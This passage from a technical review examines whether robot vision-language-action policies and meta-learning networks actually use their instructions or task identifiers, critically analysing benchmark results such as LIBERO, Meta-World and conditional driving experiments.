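If each laboratory again has four instructions and four viewpoints, but each instruction has its own viewpoint, the sum is 1 + 2 = 3 bits, which is all of H(g). The normalised value is 1, compared with 1/3 from the formula for independent factors, so the laboratory and viewpoint together identify the task. Whether diversity helps therefore depends on how collectors add it. Within a laboratory, the viewpoint gives no information about the task if collectors film every task from all four viewpoints, but it identifies the task if they film each one from a different viewpoint.

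### Objects that stay in their regions

Benchmarks often place each object within a few centimetres of a standard position. If every task has its own layout, as in LIBERO's Spatial suite, those positions identify the task. If all tasks share a layout, the policy still needs the instruction but no longer has to find the object, because it can learn that "grasp the mug" means "reach to the back left".

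Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, tested this second case in the ManiSkill simulator. An apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a marker stood on a table, and the instruction named one to grasp. All five were present every time, so the image did not give away the request. The researchers trained SmolVLA separately on four levels of random placement and ran 100 test episodes for each:

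| Where each object could be | Grasped the requested object | Ended within 5 cm of it | Grasped any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own 4 × 6 cm region | 90% | 100% | 98% |
| Its own 8 × 12 cm region | 37% | 93% | 48% |
| Its own 12 × 16 cm region | 41% | 100% | 50% |
| Anywhere in 35 × 50 cm | 2% | 4% | 12% |

More data barely helped. With fully random placement, increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 changed SmolVLA's result from 2% to 1% and the larger π0.5's from 4% to 6%.

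Emukpere and colleagues interpret the drop as a failure to connect the instruction to the right object once location stops being a cue. That is probably part of it, but random placement also makes grasping much harder. SmolVLA succeeded only 15% of the time with a single object on the table, so most of the fall from 90% happens even without a choice between objects. If a policy with that level of skill guessed among five objects, it would succeed about 3% of the time, close to the 2% they observed. With two objects, guessing should give 7 or 8%, but the result was again 2%, so a second object seems to make the task harder in some way beyond requiring a choice.

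Another of their tests avoids most of this confound. They kept the small regions but trained with each object in only three of the five, then tested it in the other two. Success fell from 44% to 0%, and the arm ended near the requested object in 2% of episodes instead of 100%. Every object and every region had appeared in training, and the reaches were no harder. Whatever the policy had learned about finding an object in three regions did not extend to the other two. It can't simply have memorised one place per object, since each had three.

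Varying both the objects and their positions can make the instruction necessary. *MESA* (2026), a benchmark that varies both from episode to episode, tested π0.5 with instructions drawn at random from the whole benchmark. π0.5's success rate dropped sharply, and it succeeded only when the task it attempted happened to be the right one.

### What rearranging cannot remove

Even in a carefully designed dataset, a scene without a door rules out going to one, as in the example from Glossop and colleagues. Suppose a robot has 64 equally common tasks and each scene allows 8 of them. Before seeing the scene, there are 6 bits of uncertainty about the task. The scene rules out 56 tasks, which removes 3 of those bits. The people collecting the data determine whether the other 3 bits of uncertainty remain, since they can record all eight tasks in that scene or only one.

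Seeing the scene in RoboFollow still removes about 2.4 of the 6.2 bits of uncertainty about which of the 75 tasks is intended, because each scene has its own set of tasks. Some of that reduction is also a design choice, since a larger table could hold the objects from several scenes. Feasibility alone rarely makes the goal input completely redundant. For example, a robot facing a door can also turn away from it, follow the wall or stay where it is.

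Custom is harder to classify. Glossop and colleagues mention a chest of drawers, for which the most likely task is "open the drawer". Closing a drawer or putting a cup on top is just as possible, but people request these tasks less often. *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (2026) found that most objects in robot datasets occur with fewer than ten verbs. In the data for RT-1, an earlier Google robot policy, "pick" and "banana" are an especially frequent pair. Collectors can record the rarer requests, but people will still ask robots to open drawers more often than to do anything else with them, so the correlation between scene and task will also hold when the robot is in use.

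## Multi-task agents that do not need the task identifier

A robot that has seen only one task per scene can do well without its goal input, but one that has practised ten tasks in the same scene usually needs it, because the tasks conflict. Researchers call a set of tasks mutually exclusive if no single function of the observation can solve all of them. An agent has to use its goal input to succeed at every task in such a set. If the tasks are not mutually exclusive, the agent may never learn to use the goal input.

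### Which tasks conflict

In classification, it is easy to tell whether a model needs the task identifier. *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (Rajendran, Irpan and Jang, 2020) gives the example of two tasks that use the same pictures of dogs and cats. The correct answer is 0 for a dog and 1 for a cat in one task, and the reverse in the other, so no function of the picture alone can be right in both.

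In control, success depends on a whole episode, so whether two tasks are mutually exclusive depends partly on how the tester scores them. Two video games with different screens are not mutually exclusive, because one network can recognise the screen and play accordingly. Two goals in one room usually are, because a robot in the middle of the room can't head for the kitchen door and the garden door at once. But if an attempt succeeds whenever the robot reaches the named door before time runs out, and there is time to reach both, the robot can solve both tasks by always visiting one door and then the other.

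The same question comes up in LIBERO's Long suite, where two tasks share a living room and differ only in which two groceries go in the basket. If the simulator checks only that the named items are in the basket, a robot that packed all four would pass either task, given enough time. If we assume it packs only two, the two tasks conflict, and one conflicting pair makes the whole suite mutually exclusive. Even so, a policy that ignored every instruction could average 90% by solving the other eight tasks and one of these two.

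Two goals can also diverge late, as in the T-shaped maze, where the junction is the only decision point. These tasks are still mutually exclusive, because a policy without a goal has to pick one branch and will be wrong for the other goal. We can therefore infer from mutual exclusivity that an agent needs the goal somewhere, but not how often it needs it.

If redundancy is complete and each task is solvable, the tasks can't be mutually exclusive, because a policy can infer the goal from the observation. The reverse doesn't hold, because two instructions that mean the same thing don't conflict, even though the observation leaves some uncertainty about which wording was used.

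### A learner that ignores its examples

The problem got its name in meta-learning, where a network trains on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. Each task consists of labelled examples, which correspond to the goal input g, and queries, which correspond to the observation o. The network's answer corresponds to the action a. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) showed that networks often learn to ignore the examples when the query already reveals the task. Its networks were small and predate VLAs by several years, but the problem has the same structure.

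The main experiment used 65 computer models of objects such as sofas and aeroplanes, with 100 grey images of each in random orientations. The network had to give the object's angle from a reference direction, on a scale from 0 to 10. Each object had its own reference direction, which the image didn't show, so for an unfamiliar object the network needed the labelled examples to work out where zero was. Each training task supplied 15 labelled examples and 15 queries for one object.

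Only 50 of the objects appeared in training. A network can learn to recognise all 50 and memorise each one's reference direction, so it doesn't need the examples. Such a network will do well in training but fail on the other 15 objects.

Yin and colleagues call this memorisation. In the notation used here, it is complete when I(â;g|o,θ) = 0, where θ stands for the trained network's weights and â for its answer. It differs from ordinary overfitting because the network can still handle new images of the training objects, but it can't handle a new task.

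They tested two learning methods. A conditional neural process, or CNP, compresses the examples into a vector and passes it to the network that answers the query. MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) starts from learned weights and takes a few gradient descent steps on the examples. MAML always processes the examples, but if the starting weights already solve every training task, the gradient steps change almost nothing.

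On the new objects, CNP's mean squared error was 8.48. If the angles are spread evenly, answering 5 every time would score about 8.3, so CNP had learned nothing that helped on these objects. MAML did better, at 5.39.

The networks that memorised also had lower training error than those that used the examples. With the white and brown tables, the two rules fit the demonstrations equally well, but here the shortcut fits better, probably because 15 examples give only an estimate of the reference direction, while a stored value can be exact. Whether a training run ended in memorisation depended on the random starting weights and the order of the data.

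In another experiment, Yin and colleagues tested what happens when the task code conflicts with the examples. The network had to predict points on a sine wave, and it could work out the wave's height from the examples. In training, the query also included a code for the height. At test time, they replaced this with a random code, and CNP predicted the wave that matched the code, whatever the examples showed.

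### Putting a price on stored information

Yin and colleagues' remedy is to make it costly for the network to store information about the training tasks. They replace each weight in part of the network with a bell curve that has a learned mean and spread, and the network draws a value from it whenever it runs. Training then minimises

prediction loss + β · KL(q(θ) ‖ N(0, 1)).

Here q(θ) is the learned distribution of the weights, N(0, 1) is a default bell curve, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q(θ) is from that default. A weight that keeps the default distribution adds nothing to the penalty, while a weight that needs a precise value adds a lot. The number β scales the penalty. Since the penalty depends only on the weights, not the outputs, it can distinguish between two networks that give the same answers in training.

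The penalty covers the layers that encode the images, but not those that learn from the labelled examples. A similar penalty on all of CNP's weights only reduced the error to 7.73, compared with 2.89 for the selective version.

They also tried limiting how much information about the query could pass through the network, but this worked less reliably. Their explanation is that an angle takes very few bits to express, so the network can work out the answer from memory and then pass on only the answer.

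The table shows the results on new tasks. The last two rows come from image classification, where Yin and colleagues gave each class a fixed label so that the image would determine the answer.

| Test | Guessing | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object angle, CNP (squared error) | about 8.3 | 8.48 | 2.89 |
| Object angle, MAML (squared error) | about 8.3 | 5.39 | 2.26 |
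| 20 handwritten characters, one example each, MAML (accuracy) | 5% | 7.8% | 83.3% |
| 5 kinds of photograph, one example each, MAML (accuracy) | 20% | 26.3% | 43.6% |

For the handwritten characters, MAML's training accuracy before it had used any examples was 99.2% without the penalty and 5.0% with it. This is direct evidence that the network trained without the penalty did not need the examples. The photograph result is less impressive than it looks, because simply choosing the most similar example gets 41.1%.

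Memorisation doesn't explain every failure either. With five photographs per class instead of one, ordinary MAML's training accuracy before it used the examples was 21%, about chance, so it had not memorised the tasks. Its accuracy on new tasks was still 41.6%, compared with 53.8% with the penalty.

The remedy relies on an argument by Yin and colleagues that a network that memorises is more complex than one that uses the examples, because it has to store something about every training task. In *APT*, Xu and colleagues made nearly the opposite argument about robots, calling the policy that ignores instructions simpler. Both could be right, since storing 50 reference directions takes far more information than storing which of two table colors means "left". If so, the penalty should help most when there are many training tasks, and it might do little for the robot with two tables.

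Choosing β is also difficult in practice. If it is too low, the network memorises, and if it is too high, the network can't store enough to do the task. Yin and colleagues chose β by testing on held-out tasks. A robotics team would need crossed cases to choose it.

### Making the tasks conflict

Rajendran and colleagues instead changed the tasks, drawing a random key for each one and using it to alter the labels of both the examples and the queries. In the angle problem, the key shifts every angle by the same amount, as if the reference direction had moved. The network must then work out the shift from the examples to find the right answer, even for a familiar object.

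They prove that this raises the uncertainty about the answer by exactly the entropy of the key:

H(a′|o) = H(a|o) + H(key),

where a′ is the altered label. The result requires that the image and the altered label together determine both the key and the original label. Four equally likely shifts add 2 bits. Shuffling five class labels doesn't meet the condition, because there are 120 possible orders and any one image can have only five labels. The uncertainty about its label then rises from 0 to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits.

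Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, also contributed to MAML's poor score on the angle problem. Yin and colleagues' version included it, and removing it cut the error from 5.39 to 3.74. Random shifts reduced the error further to 2.34, close to the 2.26 that Yin and colleagues got with their own penalty.

Changing the tasks this way can make them more varied as well as mutually exclusive. To separate the two effects, Rajendran and colleagues trained MAML on photographs in three ways. With fixed groups of five classes and fixed labels, accuracy on new classes was 30.2%. Shuffling the labels within the same groups raised it to 42.7%, and mixing classes between groups raised it to 46.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from making the tasks mutually exclusive.

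Shuffling the labels did not help two other methods, prototypical networks and matching networks. They classify an image by comparing it with the examples, so they cannot store a label for each class. Their scores were low with fixed groups and improved only when the groups were mixed, which points to a lack of variety. Rajendran and colleagues instead count the low scores as further evidence of a general problem with tasks that don't conflict.

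They also found a case where tasks that didn't conflict caused hardly any harm. On handwritten characters in groups of five, MAML reached 98.1% with fixed labels and 98.7% with shuffled and mixed ones. Yin and colleagues had reported 7.8% on the same dataset. The tests differ in several ways, including the number of characters per task and the use of early stopping, which ends training before the network fits the training tasks too closely. In both tests the image determined the label. This redundancy made memorisation possible but didn't determine how much harm memorisation did.

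Later researchers looked for ways to avoid relabelling. *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava, 2021) leaves the tasks unchanged and adds a training term that pushes apart what the network learns from different tasks' examples. It reports an accuracy gain of about 36% on handwritten characters. *Improving Generalization in Meta-Learning via Meta-Gradient Augmentation* (2023) reports that making tasks mutually exclusive stops memorisation only briefly. A network that ignores the examples can't do better than guessing while the labels keep changing, so memorisation presumably returns after the labels stop changing.

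Relabelling works only when the labels are arbitrary. Yin and colleagues mention a system that recommends drugs based on a patient's symptoms and history, where nobody can reassign drugs to symptoms at random. Robot actions are not arbitrary either, so someone who wants "open the drawer" to conflict with another task in the same scene has to supply actions for that other task.

### Task numbers and demonstrations

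Designers of multi-task agents often tell the agent which task it has. This is common in Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tasks for one robot arm. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) uses ten of these tasks, including opening a drawer, closing a drawer and inserting a peg. One of its agents receives 39 numbers describing the robot and nearby objects, plus a one-hot task identifier, a list of ten digits with a 1 in the current task's position and 0s elsewhere.

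*PaCo* (2022) says the extra digits ensure that no two tasks share an input, so that the policy can recognise its task. But the 39 numbers may already do that. *Meta-World+* (2025) explains that all 50 tasks use the same format, with zeros in place of the second object's position when a task has only one object. Those zeros narrow down the possible tasks. The drawer's position can narrow them further, because a robot can only close a drawer that starts open.

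A task number specifies what the robot should do, while a goal position specifies only where to put something. *PaCo* separates tasks that use the same skill with different goals from tasks that need different skills. Running in different directions belongs to the first group. The agent needs to know the direction because these tasks require different actions from the same starting position. Many Meta-World tasks need different skills and also involve different objects, so the agent may not need the task number.

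In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained DeepMind's Gato, a single network with about 1.2 billion parameters, on 604 tasks, including Atari games, image captioning and stacking blocks. The kind of input often shows the kind of output needed, since a game screen calls for button presses and a robot's sensor readings call for arm movements. But tasks within one domain can share a robot and an input format, so the network sometimes needs more information, which Gato got from demonstrations instead of task numbers.

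Reed and colleagues indicated the task to Gato by placing part of another episode of the same task before a quarter of the training sequences. Half of these prompts came from the end of an episode, so they often showed the desired result. The other three quarters of the training sequences had no prompt, so the network was often trained to infer the task from the rest of its input. In tests, Gato received a successful demonstration by default. A high score with the correct demonstration therefore doesn't show how much Gato relied on it.

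### An agent with neither

In *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent*, Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues (2024) introduce JAT, an agent that receives neither a task number nor a demonstration to identify its task. JAT is less than a sixth of Gato's size and learned Atari, Meta-World and other control tasks, along with some text and captioning. They argue that it can usually identify its task anyway. A single frame is enough to recognise an Atari game. BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with written instructions, is different because the observation contains the instruction, which is a goal input that the agent may well need.

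This left Meta-World as the only control domain where they expected ambiguity. To measure the effect of that ambiguity, they picked ten of the tasks at random and compared a separate agent for each task, one agent for all ten, and one agent for all ten that also received the previous step's reward. The reward can help identify the task, since each task rewards different behaviour, but only after the agent has acted.

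The single agent without rewards reached 97.6% of the expert score. Gallouédec and colleagues conclude that identifying the task is a minor problem and that demonstrations are often unnecessary.

However, 97.6% is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the results, so an agent that failed two of the ten tasks every time could still score close to 100%. The gap between the arrangements was larger in the ordinary average, and Gallouédec and colleagues explain that the agent often failed on the few tasks that it couldn't tell apart. The observation was therefore enough for most of the ten tasks, but the 97.6% figure largely hides how much worse the agent did without an identifier on the few tasks that needed one.

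Adding the reward seems to have helped little. Runs with it beat runs without it 51.8% of the time, with a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points, so the result is compatible with no effect.

Trained on all 50 Meta-World tasks, JAT scored no better than a random agent at basketball. Gallouédec and colleagues suspect that it could not identify the task, but leave this open. JAT also got 96% of the expert score on one task that involves sliding a plate sideways but only 16% on another such task. Confusion between tasks could explain the gap, but so could a difference in difficulty. Training the same network with task numbers would help distinguish these explanations.

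### Commands at junctions

Driving is an older example of a task where the policy needs a goal only some of the time. On an open road, the camera image is usually enough to decide how to steer. At a junction it isn't, because the same view can precede a left turn, a right turn or neither. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, therefore trained networks on human driving and four commands: continue, left, straight and right. When approaching a junction, the driver pressed a button for the intended direction.

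Codevilla and colleagues compared two ways of using the command. In the first, the network processes the command alongside the image and the car's speed, but they point out that nothing forces the network to take the command into account. In the second, which they call branched, the network has a separate output section for each command. All sections share the same image processing, and the command selects which section controls the car.

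Each network trained on two hours of driving in one simulated town, then made 50 trips there and 50 in an unfamiliar town:

| What the network received | Trips completed, training town | Trips completed, new town |
|---|---|---|
| No command | 20% | 26% |
| Direction to the destination | 24% | 30% |
| Command as an ordinary input | 78% | 52% |
| Command as a switch between branches | 88% | 64% |

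The biggest improvement came from having a command at all. Even the ordinary input worked fairly well, as one would expect when the same junction calls for different turns in different episodes. The data sampling probably helped too. Each training batch had equal numbers of samples for the four commands, so about three quarters came from the approach to a junction, where the command can matter, a much larger share than in ordinary driving.

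The network in the second row failed in a different way. It received an accurate pointer to its destination at every step and responded to it by veering off the road to take a more direct route. It had not learned to convert a direction into a sequence of turns.

The branched network completed five more trips out of 50 than the network with the ordinary input in the first town and six more in the second, which is modest evidence that branching helps. On a small physical truck, the branched network missed no turns, while the other missed 11.1%.

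A switch guarantees that each command selects different weights, but not that those weights have learned different behaviour. In the example of the robot with white and brown tables, a branch for "place right" would train only on brown tables and movements to the right. It could succeed by always going right, so it would not need to learn to infer the direction from the table's colour. It would still have to cope with a white table, which it had never seen in training, but the shared image layers would have processed white tables for the other branch.

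Branches need a short, fixed list of commands, which rules out open-ended instructions. Each branch also learns from only its own share of the data, so several branches may have to learn the same driving skills separately. *End-to-end Steering for Autonomous Vehicles via Conditional Imitation Co-learning* (Kishky, Eraqi and Elsayed, 2024) links the branches so that they can learn from each other, and reports more successful driving in unfamiliar environments.

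### Giving a trained agent the wrong goal

Comparing networks that trained with and without a goal shows whether the goal helps, but not how a finished agent responds when its goal doesn't match the scene. *TaskFrame* (2026) tests this in a game agent made up of a planner, which turns an instruction and an image into an internal goal, and a controller, which acts on that goal. The researchers kept the trained model fixed and changed only the goal during tasks that involved killing a cow, sheep, pig or zombie:

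| Goal given to the controller | Success at the killing task |
|---|---|
| Correct goal | 51% |
| Correct instruction, but the planner doesn't see the image | 31% |
| Empty instruction | 25% |
| Instruction for another task, such as mining | 13% |

The agent clearly uses its goal input, since it killed the target about half as often with the wrong instruction as with an empty one. But it also infers some of the task from the scene, because with no instruction it still succeeded a quarter of the time, and 42% of the time when the target was a cow. The 13% kill rate under the wrong instruction doesn't count every time the agent followed the scene instead, because it leaves out failed attempts to kill the target.

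In the second row, however, where the planner was not given the image, the correct instruction did only slightly better than an empty one, and the difference could be due to chance. Much of the benefit of the correct goal may therefore come from the details the planner adds about the scene rather than from naming the task. But the controller may also have done badly because goals made without an image were unfamiliar to it.

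*Decision Transformer with Task-Aware Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides less direct evidence. It describes an agent that learns from recorded data and uses language to identify its task. Among the training terms that shape the agent's representations, removing the one that aligns them with language hurt performance most on all four benchmarks. In one benchmark, a simulated ant must run in a different direction for each task, so the tasks conflict. But the experiment changed how the agent learned to represent tasks, and did not test how a trained agent acts when the task description is missing or incorrect.

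## Do current robot policies ignore their instructions?

Several recent papers conclude that VLAs largely ignore their instructions. That conclusion tends to run together three claims: that the scene contains enough information to do the task, that a policy trained with instructions doesn't use them, and that redundancy in the training data is the reason. A scene can be sufficient even if the policy follows its instructions anyway, and a policy can ignore instructions for reasons other than redundancy. The claims therefore need different experiments:

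| What researchers change | What the result can establish |
|---|---|
| They train a policy without instructions | Whether the scene is enough to do the task |
| They change the instruction given to a finished policy | Whether that policy uses its instructions |
| They change how well the training scenes predict the task | Whether redundancy makes policies ignore instructions |

### Training without instructions

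Lian and colleagues trained a VLA with the instruction removed from every example and compared it with the same network trained normally. Both versions learned from all four LIBERO suites together and made 500 test attempts per suite:

| Suite | Trained without instructions | Trained with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

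The Goal result is almost exactly what guessing would produce. A policy that picked one of the ten tasks at random and performed it as well as the full model would succeed 9.7% of the time. In Long, only one pair of tasks shares a scene, and guessing between those two should by itself lower success by about nine points, more than the six-point drop observed. In Spatial, removing the instructions lowered success by nearly eight points, too much to be chance, even though the arrangement identifies the task. Perhaps the network sometimes misjudges which of the two identical bowls the arrangement indicates, and the instructions help.

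On 24 tabletop tasks from RoboCasa, a simulator of household work, the vision-only policy succeeded in an average of 44.7% of attempts and the full model in 47.8%. Differences on individual tasks were often much larger, with the vision-only policy doing better on ten and worse on 13. It moved an object from a plate to a bowl in 26% of attempts, compared with 60% for the full model, but it put a bottle in a cabinet and closed the door in 70%, compared with 46%. Two separately trained networks can differ on single tasks for reasons unrelated to language, so it's hard to say how much the instruction mattered on any one task.

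The vision-only networks' scores show that the scene is enough for most of LIBERO outside the Goal suite. Lian and colleagues present these results as evidence that standard VLAs often learn to ignore language, but the vision-only networks received no instructions, and their scores would be the same even if the full model followed every instruction perfectly. The full model's 97.4% on Goal shows that it uses its instructions there.

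### Are losses of 0.13 and 0.08 comparable?

Lian and colleagues trained policies with and without instructions on two large collections of real robot recordings, BridgeData V2 and Fractal. The training loss was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with instructions. Lian and colleagues call these losses comparable and conclude that visual shortcuts exist even in varied data.

However, 0.13 is more than 60% higher than 0.08. To judge whether that gap is small, we would need a reference point, such as the loss of a network that receives neither images nor instructions. If that loss were 0.9, the images would account for nearly all of the improvement over that network, but if it were 0.15, they would account for little of it. Some of the 0.08 also comes from unpredictable variation between demonstrators, so the missing instruction accounts for an even larger share of the loss that training can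 reduce. If the instructions only repeated what the images showed, the two losses could have been equal, so the gap suggests that the instructions in these recordings contain information that the network could not easily get from the images.

They then tested both networks in SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks different from the recordings. The vision-only network almost never succeeded, and Lian and colleagues call this the key evidence for the shortcut. It shows that a policy that sees only the scene can fail badly when the scene looks unfamiliar. But the normally trained network succeeded in 55.2% of attempts at the same four tasks. If it had learned to ignore its instructions, it should have failed too.

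Another test in the Goal suite measured how well the finished networks could predict the instruction from the image. The normally trained network had an average log loss of 8.51 nats per token, where a token is a word or part of one. A network trained with Lian and colleagues' remedy had 9.47. They interpret the lower figure as overconfidence, meaning that normal training had taught the network to guess the instruction from the scene. But a network that knew the suite's ten instructions and guessed evenly among them would have a loss of only 2.3 nats for the whole sentence. At 8.51 nats per token, the network typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 5,000. It seems more likely to have forgotten how to predict text than to have become overconfident, and Lian and colleagues report that it could no longer hold a coherent conversation.

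### Emptying the instruction

Changing the input to a finished policy is a more direct test. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, gave five VLAs a null prompt, which is an empty instruction, and compared their success with the correct one:

| Policy | Object | Goal | Spatial | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% → 96% | 98% → 12% | 92% → 58% | – |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% → 70% | 97% → 0% | – | 83% → 67% |
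| X-VLA | 100% → 60% | 94% → 10% | 98% → 48% | 88% → 28% |
| π0.5 | 91.0% → 31.6% | 92.6% → 5.8% | 91.0% → 55.0% | 86.4% → 56.6% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% → 0% | – | – | – |

Each figure for π0.5 and SmolVLA comes from 500 attempts, though all 50 attempts at a task began from the same arrangement. Each figure for OpenVLA-OFT comes from 50 attempts.

The drops in the Goal column show that the four policies tested there depend on their instructions. The Object column shows that OpenVLA-OFT doesn't need an instruction in those scenes, but not whether it would ignore one that conflicted with the scene. A policy that relied on the scene only when it had no instruction could also score 96%.

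Low scores with an empty prompt are ambiguous too. Every training example had an instruction, so removing it may disrupt the network for reasons unrelated to which task the instruction named. SmolVLA is the clearest case. It failed all 500 attempts on Object, where the scene gives away the task, and all 12 attempts in a smaller test with empty, single-token or irrelevant prompts. Yet in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, it usually still went to the original object's location when asked for a different object. These were separate tests and may have used different trained versions, but together they suggest that SmolVLA depends more on getting a normal-looking sentence than on which object the sentence names.

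X-VLA behaved similarly. On Object, it completed the original task in 60% of attempts with no instruction and in 60% to 90% with the wrong object named, so naming the wrong object did no more harm than giving no instruction. GR00T completed the original task less often with a wrong instruction (50%) than with an empty one (70%), so the wrong name seems to have drawn it away from the scene's usual task at least some of the time.

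To check whether policies failed because the instruction was empty, Grant and colleagues replaced it with the same number of filler tokens, all function words. On Goal, π0.5 then succeeded in 12 of 150 attempts, compared with 139 with the true instruction. GR00T succeeded in 3 of 100, compared with 91, and OpenVLA-OFT in 6 of 30, compared with 30. The collapse on Goal is therefore not a side effect of an empty input. On Object, where this question matters more, they tried filler only with SmolVLA, which failed all 50 attempts.

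### Asking for something else

An instruction that conflicts with the scene avoids some of this ambiguity, but the kind of conflict matters. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 attempts, compared with 26 of 30 for the ordinary instruction. This shows that "do not" has no effect, which is a narrower finding than their conclusion that π0.5 does not follow the meaning of instructions. LIBERO's demonstrations all show a robot carrying out its instruction, so they could not teach a policy what to do after "do not". A policy that responded only to the verb and the object would also fail this test, although it would be using the instruction.

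A more informative test gave π0.5 the complete instruction for another task. In Goal, where the tasks share a scene, its success at the original task fell from 91.5% to 0% over 236 attempts. In Spatial, where the layout had been paired with the original task in training, it fell only from 100% to 64.7%, though over just 34 attempts. The Spatial attempts were crossed cases, but the instructions there are also easier to confuse than those in Goal, because they all ask for a bowl on a plate and differ only in where the bowl starts.

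Grant and colleagues also changed only the object's name and recorded where the arm finished. They found no statistically significant difference between names in the Spatial, Object or Goal suite. They conclude that π0.5 needs an object name to start moving but doesn't use the name to decide where to go. This measure is weak because every task in Object ends at the basket, so an arm that correctly fetched the ketchup would finish in the same place as one that fetched the soup. Recording where the gripper first closes would be more informative.

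*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed the object in both the instruction and the success condition, for example by asking for the tomato sauce where training had asked for the alphabet soup. Success fell nearly to zero, most severely for OpenVLA-OFT. The low success rates don't show why, but in the recordings the robots still tended to go for the original object, as OpenVLA-OFT always did in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*.

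In scenes that had a single task in training, OpenVLA-OFT hardly needs an instruction, and it goes for the usual object when asked for another. This is good evidence that it ignores the object's name in those scenes, even though it uses its instructions in Goal.

Fei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT with blank instructions, and one of their results conflicts with Grant and colleagues'. Both found little change on Object, but Fei and colleagues report a significant drop only on Long, not on Goal, and attribute it to long tasks needing more guidance. Grant and colleagues' figure of 12% on Goal is much easier to believe, since a policy with no instruction can only guess the task there.

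### Encoded but not used

A policy might ignore an instruction because the words never reach the part of the network that chooses actions, or because they reach it but don't affect the choice. Grant and colleagues investigated this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that use a weighted sum of a network's internal activations to test what information those activations contain. They report that probes on the late layers of each VLA identified the category of prompt, such as correct, empty or negated, with over 99% accuracy. A network can therefore represent the difference between "pick up" and "do not pick up" while the arm does the same thing in both cases.

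The detailed results support this for fewer models than the summary suggests. They give an accuracy for prompt categories only for π0.5 (99.3%). For OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T, they give a probe's accuracy at identifying the *task* (97.7% to 100%). Where each scene has only one task, a probe could identify it from the image features alone.

Even the π0.5 result concerns an easy distinction. An empty prompt differs from a full sentence in many ways, so a probe can tell them apart even if the network doesn't keep "ketchup" and "butter" separate in a form that could guide the arm. A probe also can't show whether the network uses what it encodes. Grant and colleagues tested this separately by copying activations recorded during one task into the network while it performed another.

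### Paraphrases and new tasks

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 on a harder version of LIBERO that changes the look of the objects, their positions, the background, the wording of the instruction or the task itself. Each policy had 50 attempts per task. With paraphrased instructions, such as "grab" for "pick up", the policies averaged 82% to 98% success depending on the suite, about the same as with the original wording. When the task itself changed, no policy averaged more than 2% success on any suite, even though all the objects and actions had appeared in training.

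Zhou and colleagues argue that the high scores on paraphrases come from memorised movements, not from understanding. In one example, they replaced an instruction to put the salad dressing in the basket with "xxx", and the robot made the same movements and still put the dressing in the basket. Their interpretation is reasonable for the Object suite but can't be right for Goal, where a policy that ignored the words would score about 10%. The three policies scored 93% to 98% on Goal with paraphrases, so they must have used the new wording at least well enough to tell ten tasks apart.

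The near-zero scores on changed tasks are also weaker evidence than they look. They were just as low in Goal, where the policies demonstrably use their instructions, so redundancy can't be the whole explanation. A policy may register a new instruction and still be unable to carry it out. In one example, a model could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but failed when a single instruction combined the two. OpenVLA and π0 also failed almost every attempt when the researchers kept the original instruction and only moved the objects. These policies seem to have learned rather rigid movements, which would make them fail at new tasks however well they interpreted the instructions.

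Heavier rewriting does more damage than paraphrasing. Fei and colleagues had a language model turn the instructions into longer and chattier versions, or describe the objects indirectly. Across ten policies, success fell by 25 points on average:

| Policy | Original instruction | Rewritten instruction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 81.5% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 61.0% |
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 26.8% |

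Fei and colleagues consider this a surprisingly small effect and conclude that models "tend to ignore language instructions completely". But if a policy ignored an instruction completely, rewriting it would make no difference. If a policy ignored its instructions in three suites and failed every rewritten task in Goal, its average would fall by about a quarter of its original value, assuming the suites count equally. OpenVLA-OFT's drop of 16 points could fit this pattern, but the drops for π0 and OpenVLA are too large. Either those two use their instructions in more than one suite, or long, unfamiliar sentences disrupt them in the same way that an empty prompt may.

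### Instructions that cannot be carried out

In Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration*, the researchers kept the scene fixed and made the instruction impossible. Their benchmark, ICBench, changes a few words in 30 LIBERO tasks, and each version gets 50 attempts. The scores below are success rates at the *original* task in the Goal suite:

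| What changes | Example | π0 | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 95.8% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| Description of the object | "black bowl" becomes "white bowl" | 90.2% | 93.8% | 97.8% |
| Description of the destination | "the plate" becomes "the black plate" | 84.4% | 90.4% | 98.2% |
| Both descriptions | "white bowl on black plate" | 88.2% | 94.2% | 98.4% |
| Spatial relation | "on the table" becomes "under the table" | 76.4% | 93.6% | 90.2% |

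In the Spatial and Object suites, success rates with impossible instructions ranged from 88% to 100%. Zhang and colleagues define a linguistic grounding score as the success rate with the normal instruction minus the rate with the impossible one. They interpret a score near zero as "linguistic blindness".

A policy can get such a score while depending heavily on its instructions. OpenVLA-OFT's score for a changed destination in Goal is −0.2, yet in Grant and colleagues' test the same kind of policy fell from 98% to 12% on Goal without an instruction. ICBench measures whether a policy reacts to one wrong word in an otherwise familiar sentence. OpenVLA-OFT mostly doesn't react, perhaps because "bowl" and "plate" are enough to identify one of the ten tasks.

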